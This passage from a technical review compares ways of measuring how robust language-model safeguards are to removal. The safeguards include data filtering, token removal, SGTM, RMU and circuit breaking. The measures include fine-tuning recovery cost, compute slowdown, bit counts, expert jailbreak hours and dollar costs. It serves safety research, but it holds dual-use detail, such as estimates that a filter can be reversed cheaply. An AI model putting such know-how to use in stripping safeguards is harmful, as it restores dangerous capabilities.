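They report that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, and note that this contradicts Rathi and Radford. Part of the disagreement comes from the denominator, the number of pretraining tokens. The protein models were all pretrained on the same amount of text, so the share rises whenever fine-tuning tokens increase. In the medical experiments, the share fell unless fine-tuning tokens grew faster than the model.

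At 650 million parameters, relearning viral proteins closed a loss gap of about 0.4 on those proteins and raised the loss on other proteins by only 0.011 to 0.026. The recovered ability also appeared to be genuine, because recovered and unfiltered models performed almost identically after the researchers trained them further on laboratory measurements.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars, and say that someone could reverse that paper's filter for less than 100 dollars. This assumes that a run of that length, 305 million tokens, is enough for the filtered model to catch up. A model that had not caught up by then would need a longer run or a better method.

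### What changes the count when the model stays the same

The same model can need very different amounts of compute to recover, depending on the target. For the largest protein model, matching the unfiltered model at predicting hidden amino acids took two to five times as much compute as matching it at predicting the effects of mutations. The compute needed also varied between groups of viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, some groups had recovered by the first measurement, at 0.6 exaFLOPs or less, while another took more than 4 exaFLOPs.

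A model can also reach a loss target without regaining the ability that the loss is supposed to represent. Glarou and Jaggi tested their models on medical questions once the models' loss on medical articles matched the unfiltered model's. They measured the loss on the correct answers, relative to the unfiltered model. The table shows the results at 521 million parameters.

| Method | Extra loss on medical answers before fine-tuning | Extra loss at recovery |
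|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token removal | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Filtering plus RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Filtering plus suppression | 5.33 | 2.32 |

By the official measure, all four models had recovered, but they were still much worse than the unfiltered model at medical questions. The document-filtered model had become slightly worse at them. It had read only about 120,000 tokens (90,000 words) of medical articles, which is enough to learn the style of a research paper but probably not much medicine. If the recovery target had been based on answers to medical questions, undoing each method would have taken far more fine-tuning, and the methods might have ranked differently.

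Part of the problem is that the target is the unfiltered model's loss before any fine-tuning. The unfiltered model would also get better at predicting medical articles if it trained on some. A stricter test would fine-tune both models on the same text until the filtered model's loss matched the unfiltered model's.

The number of steps a test needs depends on its batch size, the amount of text in each step. A test with twice as much text per step may need only half as many steps, even though the model reads the same number of tokens. Each step in Shilov and colleagues' test contained more than eight times as much forget text as a step in *Deep Ignorance*, so the difference between 350 steps in the first and 10,000 in the second is smaller than it looks. Counting tokens instead of steps removes most of this effect. But when batches are already large, adding more text to each step improves the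 update only slightly, so the model needs more tokens in total. Large steps also make the measurement coarser, as in the medical experiments, where recovery sometimes took only two or three steps.

The learning rate can matter more than either. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, searched for the rate that restored each model fastest. At the next rates above and below the best one, models took longer to reach the target or never reached it, so a test at one of those rates might have produced only a lower bound.

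The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, has a similar effect. Glarou and Jaggi's smallest filtered model took 0.13 million tokens to recover when they used one optimizer for both pretraining and fine-tuning, and 0.27 million when they used another. Two models with identical outputs can provably need different numbers of fine-tuning steps.

The choice of fine-tuning text affects the token count most when the ability is still present in the weights. After circuit breaking, text on almost any subject restored the ability, so the number of forget tokens needed could be close to zero. A filtered model has to learn the subject from the text, so the amount it needs depends on the text's quality and coverage. Mixing in other text also changes the count. Half of the text in the biology experiment was about other subjects, so the models that needed 92 million biology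 tokens were trained on about 184 million tokens in total.

These counts leave out the work of finding and preparing the text. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but they caution that it may not be reasonable for other kinds of data. If good text on a subject is rare or secret, collecting it could take far more work than the fine-tuning.

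## Mathematical limits on the conversions

A slowdown of 30× describes specific models trained with a given amount of compute. Developers want to apply such figures to much larger models, but they can do so reliably only if they know how the slowdown changes with scale. This change depends on the shapes of two scaling curves, one for the baseline and one for models trained with the safety measure.

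### When one multiple holds at every scale

Suppose the baseline's forget loss is α · C^−β and the treated models' forget loss follows a power law of its own, α′ · C^−β′. The effective compute is the value of C_eff for which α · C_eff^−β = α′ · C^−β′. Solving for C_eff and dividing C by the result gives the slowdown:

S = (α′/α)^(1/β) · C^(1 − β′/β)

The first factor is the same at every scale, but the second is constant only if β′ = β, which makes the two curves parallel on logarithmic axes. If β′ is smaller than β, the treated models improve more slowly than the baseline and the slowdown keeps growing. If β′ is larger, the slowdown shrinks until the treated models overtake the baseline.

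With β = 0.05 and β′ = 0.04, the exponent on C is 0.2, so 100 times more compute multiplies the slowdown by 100^0.2, or about 2.5. The table starts from a measured slowdown of 30× and shows how it changes with more compute, keeping β at 0.05.

| β′ | Slowdown with 100× more compute | Slowdown with 1,000,000× more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 19× | 8× |
| 0.050 | 30× | 30× |
| 0.045 | 48× | 119× |
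| 0.040 | 75× | 475× |
| 0.035 | 119× | 1,900× |

Neighboring rows differ by only 0.005 in the exponent, which is hard to measure because it changes the loss by only about 3.5 percent over the 890-fold range of compute in Rathi and Radford's study. Their filtered models did have smaller exponents on medical text than the baseline, so the slowdowns of 30× and 7,000× for the two filtering methods are specific to models with 1.8 billion parameters.

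### Exchange rates that change with scale

Research outside safety has found both parallel and diverging curves. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied how the gap between two kinds of test text changes as models grow. They divide the error on one by the error on the other and fit

G = γ · F^Δβ

where F is compute, γ is the initial gap and Δβ is the difference between the two exponents. If G instead compares a treated model's loss with the baseline's, raising it to the power 1/β gives the slowdown formula above.

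Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. As compute increased, gaps between academic subjects mostly closed. With one dataset, loss on humanities questions started 29 percent higher than on science and engineering questions and ended within 5 percent. Gaps between national varieties of English changed less uniformly. Compared with American English, Canadian English improved faster, while Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind by 0.3 to 0.9 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. Some varieties changed places in the ranking.

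Converting drifts in relative loss to compute magnifies them, so even drifts of less than 1 percent can matter. If β is 0.05 and the relative loss rises by 0.5 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, the slowdown rises by about 10 percent per tenfold increase.

The effect of additional compute also depends on whether developers use it for a larger model or more text. Held and colleagues found that the gaps between varieties of English shifted when they enlarged the model and kept the amount of text fixed, but hardly changed when they kept the model's size fixed and added text. A slowdown measured while increasing both may therefore not apply to a small model trained for much longer, even if the total compute is the same.

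After subtracting the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, Gundlach and colleagues found exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the older LSTM. This difference is large enough to explain why the transformer's advantage grew as the loss fell. But modern and early transformers had nearly equal exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, so a single multiple describes the improvements between them fairly well.

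Extrapolating with unequal exponents is risky. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the advances they considered together made training 3,360 times more efficient at 2023 compute budgets. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent up or down, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so most of the compute range behind these estimates lies beyond their experiments.

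*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a milder case. A training method that adds parameters partway through was 1.6 times as efficient as ordinary training at 10²⁰ FLOP, the largest budget in the main series of models. The fitted curves predict that it will be 1.8 times as efficient at 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOP and 2.7 times at 10²⁵. The researchers trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model at 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOP, and its loss matched the prediction. Such a test is more informative than a close fit to small models because it checks the extrapolation directly.

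An exchange rate can also fall and then rise. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute developers would waste by dividing it between model size and training text according to an early rule instead of a later, better one. The waste shrinks as compute budgets approach the range that the early rule's creators tested, then grows beyond it. A series of models that ended near the low point would not show the increase. Rathi and Radford's worry about U-shaped scaling concerns the opposite reversal.

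A multiple can grow relative to one baseline and stay constant relative to another. In the same study, the newest transformers became about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, because developers trained them with more and more compute, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stayed at twofold. Whether a safety measure's slowdown grows could likewise depend on the baseline.

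Multiples measured in separate experiments can't just be multiplied together to get a combined effect. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested one at a time would have given a combined gain of 21.7× if their separate gains had multiplied, but together they gave 7.9×. Two safety measures that each cause a 10× slowdown might therefore cause much less than a 100× slowdown together, particularly if they remove the same knowledge.

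*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as a helpful simplification, while acknowledging that it reduces progress to a single dimension and misses how progress depends on scale. This is reasonable for a rough forecast of the whole economy, but a developer deciding whether one model is safe needs to know the slowdown at that model's scale.

### What happens when a fit leaves out the floor

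Many scaling laws include a floor, the loss that remains however much compute goes into training:

ℓ = E + A · C^−b

The floor E exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9 for their web text and cite estimates between 1.68 and 2.01 for similar collections. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, lists other published formulas that have no such term. Shilov and colleagues also left out E when they converted losses on biology articles.

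On logarithmic axes, a loss curve with a floor E is steep at low compute and flattens as the loss approaches E. A fit without the floor approximates this curve with a straight line. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the line's slope depends on the range of compute chosen.

Suppose the true loss floor is 2 and the true exponent is 0.1. A baseline trained with 1 unit of compute has a loss of 4.0, and one trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 3.0. A straight line through these two points on log-log axes has an exponent of 0.042. For treated models trained with 1,000 units, the table compares the true slowdown with the slowdown calculated from the line.

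| Treated model's loss | True slowdown | Slowdown from the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 56× | 40× |
| 4.5 | 9,300× | 17,000× |
| 5.0 | 58,000× | 216,000× |

The straight line underestimates the slowdown between the two baselines and overestimates it past the weaker one, where the error grows quickly. Rathi and Radford's 7,000× figure appears to come from extending such a line past the weaker baseline, so a floor alone would make the true figure smaller.

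Leaving out the floor also distorts trends. If a safety measure always causes a 100× slowdown, each treated model has the loss of a baseline with a hundredth of its compute, which lies on a steeper part of the curve. Straight-line fits would therefore give the treated models a larger exponent than the baseline, and the slowdown would seem to shrink with scale. Rathi and Radford found smaller exponents in their filtered models, so a missing floor cannot by itself explain why their slowdowns grow.

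A safety measure might also raise the floor. If some medical facts appear only in medical text, a filtered model's loss on that text could level off above the baseline's floor. A baseline of some fixed size would then match even the largest filtered model, so the slowdown would grow in proportion to the filtered model's compute. No amount of compute would let the filtered model match a sufficiently large baseline, and Gundlach and colleagues note that a compute multiple can be undefined in such cases. A single multiple therefore requires equal floors as well as equal exponents.

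Fitting a floor takes more data, since it adds a third unknown to a curve that researchers often fit to a handful of models. Gundlach and colleagues found that choosing any floor between 1.6 and 2.2 affected the totals much less than changing the gap between exponents did. However, they compared training methods on ordinary web text, and a specialist forget set has its own floor, which may be far from 1.9.

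Even a well-fitted curve only summarizes past measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size but may break down beyond the observed range. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says that the scaling-law formula itself may be an artifact of overly restrictive fits.

### A formal definition of recovery time

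Retraining experiments raise a different mathematical problem, because the person who fine-tunes the model chooses how to do it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time in a way that makes this choice explicit. A fine-tuning protocol P specifies which weights can change, the optimizer, the learning rate and how the program samples the text. If θ stands for the released weights and θ_t for the weights after *t* steps, the recovery time is

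τ(θ, P) = the smallest *t* for which E[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε

Here L is the loss on the fine-tuning data, ε is the threshold for recovery, and E now means the average over the randomness in the protocol. If the loss never reaches the threshold, the recovery time is infinite.

A developer who guarantees that recovery takes at least B steps is making a claim about every protocol that the guarantee covers. B therefore cannot exceed the recovery time of the fastest one:

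B ≤ the minimum of τ(θ, P) over all permitted protocols P

If one retraining protocol takes 10,000 steps and another takes 50, the developer can guarantee at most 50, no matter how many slower protocols the experiments included. An untested protocol could be faster still, so retraining experiments can only disprove a guarantee.

The set of permitted protocols has to be broad enough to be realistic. A guarantee that covers only one learning rate is easy to check but useless against someone who picks another. But if the set includes every possible change to the weights, someone could replace all the weights with those of an unrestricted model in one step.

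The protocol that takes the fewest steps may not use the fewest tokens, so a guarantee in steps does not automatically give a guarantee in tokens. Rosati and colleagues count only fine-tuning steps and point out that a guarantee in compute must also account for any work done beforehand.

### Why removing information is not enough

One way to seek a guarantee is to show that the model contains no information about the dangerous subject. Researchers can quantify this with mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a filter removes every document in a harmful collection, the weights are independent of that collection, so the mutual information is zero. For unlearning, the corresponding goal is that nobody can work out the right answers from the model's internal activity.

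Rosati and colleagues prove that mutual information at release cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery. Mutual information at release measures what the weights or activity reveal before fine-tuning starts, while recovery time depends on how the predictions change as fine-tuning changes the weights.

They illustrate part of the argument with a model whose single parameter θ is also its prediction. The loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is the correct answer. The model starts at θ = 0 and trains on a sequence of T items, with learning rate η. One item is harmful, and its answer Y is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The answer to every other item is 0.

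The harmful item moves θ from 0 to ηY. Each later item multiplies θ by 1 − η. If the harmful item is in position *i*, counting from 0, the parameter therefore ends at

θ = η(1 − η)^(T − *i* − 1) · Y

The final parameter always has the same sign as Y, so its exact value reveals Y. The weights therefore contain one full bit about the harmful item, wherever it came in the sequence. The loss on that item still depends on its position, because later training shrinks the prediction toward 0.

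Fine-tuning on the harmful item with learning rate γ multiplies the loss by (1 − γ)² at each step. The table uses ten training items, η = 0.5 and a recovery threshold of 0.01. It also includes a model that never saw the harmful item.

| Harmful item | Information about Y | Loss at release | Steps if γ = 0.1 | Steps if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last in training | 1 bit | 0.125 | 12 | 1 |
| First in training | 1 bit | 0.499 | 19 | 1 |
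| Left out | 0 bits | 0.500 | 19 | 1 |

At the lower learning rate, moving the item from last to first raises the recovery time from 12 steps to 19 without changing the information. The model that never saw the item also takes 19 steps, although it has none of the information and the model that saw the item first has the full bit. At the higher learning rate, all three models recover in one step, so a guarantee that recovery takes at least two steps could not cover both learning rates.

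The example relies on exact arithmetic. When the harmful item comes first, the parameter ends at about +0.001 or −0.001, and rounding to two decimal places would erase the bit. Rosati and colleagues note that rounding or noise would change the amount of information. They also tested the effect of data order on a 160-million-parameter language model, using a news classification task and a text generation task. Recovery tended to be faster when the target data came later in training. These experiments did not measure mutual information, so they confirm only that order matters.

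In another of their examples, the model's predictions initially carry no information about the answer, but it recovers in a single step. The input X is either +1 or −1, the correct answer equals X, and the model predicts *a*X. At release *a* is 0, so the prediction is always 0. One step of fine-tuning with a learning rate of 1 sets *a* to 1, which makes every prediction correct. The model could learn this quickly because the input already contained the information the task required. Similarly, a language model trained without any virology might have learned enough general biology to pick up the subject quickly.

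Rosati and colleagues tested the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* and found that models with identical behavior can differ in how many steps they need to recover. The difference can be large enough to reverse the ranking of filtered and unfiltered models. They used three fine-tuning runs for each comparison and stopped after 293 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' original test ran for 10,000. They limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, and say that filtering and unlearning can still be useful because either might slow recovery in ways that mutual information does not measure. In their introduction, they go further and suggest that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance, but three short runs for each comparison are weak evidence for that.

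Guaranteeing that a safeguard will last would require a limit on how much progress any permitted protocol can make at every step. Rosati and colleagues instead prove that, under certain conditions on the gradients, recovery takes at most a certain number of steps. This result helps identify safeguards that will fail quickly, but it cannot be used to guarantee that one will last.

### Counting bits instead of tokens

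Counting the tokens needed for recovery treats every token as equally informative, including those the model already predicts perfectly. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting bits instead, to distinguish teaching a model a new ability from eliciting one it has but does not show.

The unit comes from data compression. A model that gives the correct answer probability *p* can encode that answer in −log₂ *p* bits, which is its loss on the answer in base 2. A sender can use this to transmit the answers to a set of training questions to a receiver who has the questions and an identical copy of the starting model. The sender encodes the first answer using the model's current prediction, both sides train their copies on that answer, and they repeat this for each remaining answer. An answer takes many bits if the model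 gave it a low probability, and almost none if the probability was close to 1.

The excess description length is the total number of bits sent, minus the number that the fully trained model would need for the same number of new answers:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_(*i*−1); x_*i*, y_*i*) − *n* · L_test

The sum runs over the *n* training examples, each with a question x_*i* and an answer y_*i*. The loss ℓ is computed with the weights from just before the model trains on that example, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. The result estimates how much the model learned from the data that also helps it with new questions. If the training answers are random, the expected value is zero, because the model learns nothing it can use on new questions.

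For example, suppose two models both start with a loss of 5 bits per answer and reach 1 bit after training on 1,000 questions. One has a latent ability, so its loss stays at 5 for ten questions and then drops to 1. Its excess description length is 10 × 4, or 40 bits. The other has to learn the subject, and its loss falls steadily over all 1,000 questions. Its loss averages 2 bits above the final value, so its excess description length is 1,000 × 2, or 2,000 bits. The two models would perform the same on tests before and after training.

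*Bits That Count* (2026), the companion study, found in experiments that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. It also found that a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock much of a model's maximum performance. The experiments covered several model families and tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions.

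As the amount of training data grows, the bits absorbed per example fall from the start if the model already has the ability, but can rise first if it has to learn something new. Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with a task in which the model must learn many separate concepts before it can generalize. With 100 equally common concepts, the model needs about 520 random examples on average to see every one. In another experiment, teaching a model multiplication in advance reduced the information needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100, which supports the idea that the measure responds to prior knowledge.

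An earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), limited the number of parameters that could change instead of counting bits. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95 percent. Because so few parameters cannot store much new knowledge, the models must already have had most of what they needed.

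A bit count could help show whether a safety measure removed knowledge or only suppressed it. If a few dozen bits restored an unlearned model's knowledge of virology, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. A count in the millions would suggest that the model had to relearn the subject. Unlike measuring the data or compute needed for recovery, counting bits does not require an unfiltered baseline to set the target.

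However, measuring excess description length still requires choosing a protocol. Donoway and colleagues state that the result depends on the training algorithm, including the optimizer and learning rate. Batch size also matters. The model encodes a whole batch before it updates, so larger batches can increase the number of bits measured for the same learning. Even if the count is high under one protocol, another might need far fewer bits.

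A low bit count is also ambiguous. In Rosati and colleagues' example of one-step recovery, the model reveals nothing about the answers at release, yet a single answer with two possible values, which carries at most one bit, is enough to teach it the task. The bit count makes this look like a latent ability, even though the model had never shown it or been trained on it.

Answer format can also distort the count. A model may learn to write "The answer is" from its first examples before it learns anything about the subject, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The measure also averages over all the test questions, so a fact that saves 5 bits on 1 percent of them adds only 0.05 bits to the average, even if those questions are about making a weapon.

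## Whether the units rank methods the same way

Equivalent exposure, slowdown and recovery cost would be easy to use together if they always ranked safety measures the same way. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with data filtering in all three units, so we can check this directly from their results. The table shows exposure as leakage and their compute penalties converted to slowdowns.

| Unit | Experiment | Filtering | SGTM | SGTM's lead |
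|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Spanish stories, 64 million parameters | 1 | 0.005–0.02 | 50–200× |
| Slowdown on the forget set | Wikipedia biology, 254 million parameters | 20× (weak), 25× (strict) | 100× | 4–5× |
| Recovery cost | Same Wikipedia models | 325 steps (weak), 350 (strict) | 350 steps | None to 1.1× |

SGTM never ranks behind filtering, but its lead ranges from very large to negligible. Some of that range could be because the leakage figures come from a different dataset and a smaller model. There are no equivalent figures for the Wikipedia models, because calculating them would require knowing how many biology tokens were in articles with other labels, which can't be determined from the labels.

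Slowdown and the retraining needed for recovery show different gaps between SGTM and the strict filter, mostly because fine-tuning lowers a high loss quickly. SGTM's loss on biology stayed above the strict filter's for only the first 150 steps of retraining, and both models reached the baseline's loss at step 350. Suppose fine-tuning halves a model's excess loss every 50 steps. A model that starts with twice the excess then needs only 50 more steps, even if the same difference in loss corresponds to a tenfold difference in compute on the baseline's scaling curve. Both measures come from the same models, so a difference in models can't explain the discrepancy. Rounding isn't enough to explain it either, since it leaves SGTM's lead in slowdown somewhere between about 2× and 11×.

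The most useful figure depends on the decision. Leakage is most useful to a developer whose classifier misses a lot of text. Slowdown matters more if the developer keeps the weights private, since users then get the model as it is. For an open-weight release, the developer needs to know how much further training it takes to recover the removed knowledge, and by that measure SGTM is no better than strict filtering. SGTM might still be the better choice, because it preserved more knowledge of neighboring subjects.

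### Unlearning goes from first to last

The rankings differ much more for unlearning. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the model treated with RMU had the highest loss on medical text. Slowdown depends only on loss, so RMU would rank first by that measure, ahead of even token removal, which had a 7,000× slowdown. But RMU ranks last by the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo it.

Equivalent exposure is undefined if a treated model's loss is higher than that of a model that has seen no forget text. The baseline curve starts at that untrained point, so no number of forget tokens corresponds to the higher loss. This is a useful warning sign, because removing all knowledge of Spanish would only raise the loss to the level of a model that has never seen any. The additional loss must come from something else, such as suppressed knowledge or general damage.

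The filtering methods ranked in the same order under both units in Rathi and Radford's study. Token removal beat document filtering by a factor of about 230 in slowdown and about 9 in recovery cost. Much of the slowdown figure is extrapolated, but the factor is still about 30 within the measured range. So far, methods that keep knowledge out of the weights have ranked in the same order under both units, though the size of the differences between them has varied. The order changes when one of the methods hides knowledge that the model already has.

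### Comparing fine-tuning across papers

Two papers that report fine-tuning can still be hard to compare, so the table converts the results of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) and the SGTM paper into the same units.

| Measure | *Deep Ignorance* | SGTM | Larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | 6.9 billion | 254 million | |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | 5.1 billion | |
| Fine-tuning steps | 10,000 | 350 | *Deep Ignorance*, 29× |
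| Fine-tuning tokens | 305 million | 184 million | *Deep Ignorance*, 1.7× |
| Fine-tuning sequences | 160,000 | 179,000 | SGTM, 1.1× |
| Fine-tuning compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | *Deep Ignorance*, 45× |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 0.055% | 3.6% | SGTM, 65× |

The compute figures use the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. SGTM's token count includes the half of its fine-tuning text that was not about biology. Counting only forget tokens gives 305 million for *Deep Ignorance* and 92 million for SGTM, which increases the lead of *Deep Ignorance* from 1.7× to 3.3×.

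The number of sequences is the number of steps times the batch size. O'Brien and colleagues used this number to compare their test with earlier ones. The SGTM figure assumes the same sequence length as in pretraining. Each step in *Deep Ignorance* used 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, so 305 million tokens would fill about 9,300 steps if every sequence were full length. Either the figure of 10,000 steps is rounded or some sequences were shorter.

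The ranking reverses in the last row because the *Deep Ignorance* models had trained on 108 times as much text.

The two columns also record different events. SGTM's figures mark the point where the model caught up with its baseline, whereas those from O'Brien and colleagues mark the end of their planned test. To match SGTM's 3.6 percent, their filtered models would have had to withstand about 20 billion tokens of training, 65 times the length of the test. O'Brien and colleagues also scored answers to questions, while Shilov and colleagues measured loss.

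A simpler reason not to use the table to rank filtering against SGTM is that the strict filter in the Wikipedia experiment also took 350 steps to undo, so every figure in the SGTM column applies equally to that filter. If the column were labeled with that filter instead, the table would show one filtering result ahead of another by 45× in compute and behind it by 65× in share of pretraining.

Two document filters can be even further apart. In both experiments, the filtered model was trained until it matched the unfiltered model's loss on the forget text. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed 0.10 million tokens of medical articles. Undoing the weak filter on Wikipedia took 85 million tokens of biology, 850 times as many, in a model a quarter of the size.

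The difference in test text probably explains much of this gap. The unfiltered Wikipedia model had trained on biology articles of the same kind as the test articles, so the filtered model had a lot to learn before it could match it. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on educational web pages and tested on research papers. Their unfiltered model had trained on less of that kind of writing, so a filtered model could match it after learning a little about how research papers are written.

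Comparing two papers through a method they share doesn't avoid these problems, because the result depends on which shared method is used. In one paper, undoing SGTM took 7 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU. In the other, undoing token removal took 13 times as much as undoing RMU. Linking the papers through RMU therefore makes token removal about 1.9 times as resistant as SGTM. Linking them through document filtering, with the weak filter on the Wikipedia side, makes it about 8 times as resistant. The ratios are reported correctly, but the two results differ by a factor of four because neither RMU nor document filtering was equally strong in both studies.

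### Information in the prompt

All of these figures concern what a model learned in training. A user can also supply information in the prompt, and a model may be able to use that information even if it was never trained on the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness, although they did not test it.

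The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, but that number can't be converted into an equivalent length of text in a prompt, such as an abstract of a few hundred tokens. The abstract helps with one question and leaves the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning can improve a model's answers across a whole subject. So even when a model needs many tokens of fine-tuning to recover filtered knowledge, that number doesn't indicate how well it will use a document in its prompt.

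The open-book test also reverses the ranking of filtering and circuit breaking, the post-training safeguard that fine-tuning quickly undid. Filtering withstood fine-tuning much better, but it did much worse than circuit breaking when the model was given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models fail biology questions even when the abstract contained the answer. Combining the two covered more cases than either alone, but no combination O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

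How much this weakness matters depends on who has the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the relevant text could also read it without a model's help, so the model may add little. The weakness could even be useful if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer could connect the model to a restricted library only for trusted users.

### Refusals and dispositions

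Refusal is also hard to express in tokens of exposure. Researchers can count the tokens in text that teaches a model about a virus, but there is no separate body of text to count for a tendency to refuse, flatter or insult people, because such tendencies depend on how the model uses language that appears throughout its training data.

O'Brien and colleagues propose this distinction to explain why filtering worked for them but less well in studies of toxic text. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove most of that part. Toxicity requires no special knowledge. When they tested models from one of those studies, the filtered models were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. They present the distinction as a hypothesis, and it rests on comparisons between studies that differed in other ways.

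Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment shows that a slowdown is a poor predictor of this kind of behavior. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions from consumers while answering general requests normally, then tested them on new examples.

| Model | Slowdown on medical text | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1× | Reference level | Reference level |
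| Document filtering | About 30× | Only slightly more often than general requests | Much too frequent |
| Token removal | More than 7,000× | Twice the reference level | No notable increase |

Measured by slowdown, document filtering is better than no filtering. But it was worse than no filtering for teaching a model when to refuse, while token removal was better than no filtering. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained with token removal learns to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to recognize a medical question. The distinction is coarse, and models trained on filtered data had trouble telling neurology text from infectious disease text, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse one and answer the other.

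Recovery cost applies to refusals in a limited sense, because a researcher can measure how much fine-tuning it takes to remove one. But this measures how strongly the model tends to refuse, and a model that has stopped refusing may or may not be able to answer correctly.

### Expert hours

Most people use AI models through a company's website or programming interface and cannot change the weights. For models accessed this way, testers often report how long an expert takes to get past the safeguards. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares two leading systems released six months apart. In tests of biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak (an attack that works across many harmful requests) for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

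Nearly all the effort of prompting goes into finding a prompt that works. Hours measure that effort, but compute almost entirely leaves it out, because typing a prompt takes a trivial amount of computation. The hours needed also depend on skill, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

The number of hours also depends on whether someone has already done the work. In the 10-minute case, the expert applied a vulnerability that was already public, whereas the later system required a new attack. The same is true of fine-tuning, because anyone who restores an ability in an open-weight model can share the new weights, and the next person then has almost nothing left to do. Both units measure the effort of the first person who succeeds. A company can block a known attack on a system it runs itself, but not on weights that people have already downloaded.

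The 40-fold increase comes from one pair of systems and one kind of request. AISI found large differences between companies, and the same system's safeguards were often much easier to get past outside biology. Safeguards on open-weight models failed very quickly. More capable models were not reliably better defended. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a standard science benchmark explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. The effort a company put into its defenses seemed to matter more.

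An attack can also succeed without producing a dangerous answer. The test counts how often the system complies with harmful requests, and AISI cautions that this does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. By contrast, a slowdown reflects a model's knowledge of a subject but not how easily a user can elicit that knowledge.

Automation could make hours a less stable unit. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does the searching, computation replaces some of the expert time, and the number of hours an expert needs by hand no longer describes the attack that needs the fewest resources.

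### Money

A dollar figure can combine compute, labor and data, and it shows how little of the total may be spent on compute. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. If that is the time for one run, it amounts to 34 chip-hours, or $136 at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed in their study of protein models. For the same number of operations, Maiwald and colleagues estimated a cost of only about $50, because they assumed the chips would run more efficiently.

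Fine-tuning text can cost far more than the compute used to train on it. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the collection of datasets and tests that their fine-tuning text came from. That total covers more than the biology text, and they suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Training for a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost.

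Like the number of expert hours, the difficulty of obtaining data can change. It drops sharply once someone publishes a suitable collection, and it was low from the start for proteins because most of the relevant sequences were already public. O'Brien and colleagues also note that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

Skill is harder to express as an amount of data or compute. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes filtering as slowing or deterring people rather than blocking them, and says that reversing it has historically taken time and skill. An AI agent that can write and run the training code would reduce the time and skill needed without changing the number of operations. In October 2026, AISI reported testing whether leading coding agents could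 rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, because success would weaken controls that rely on restricting access to those tools.

### When two figures can be compared

Two methods can be compared only if they are measured against the same baseline. For a method applied to a finished model, the starting model must also be the same. RMU ranked below document filtering in two of the studies and above it in Glarou and Jaggi's because the starting models differed.

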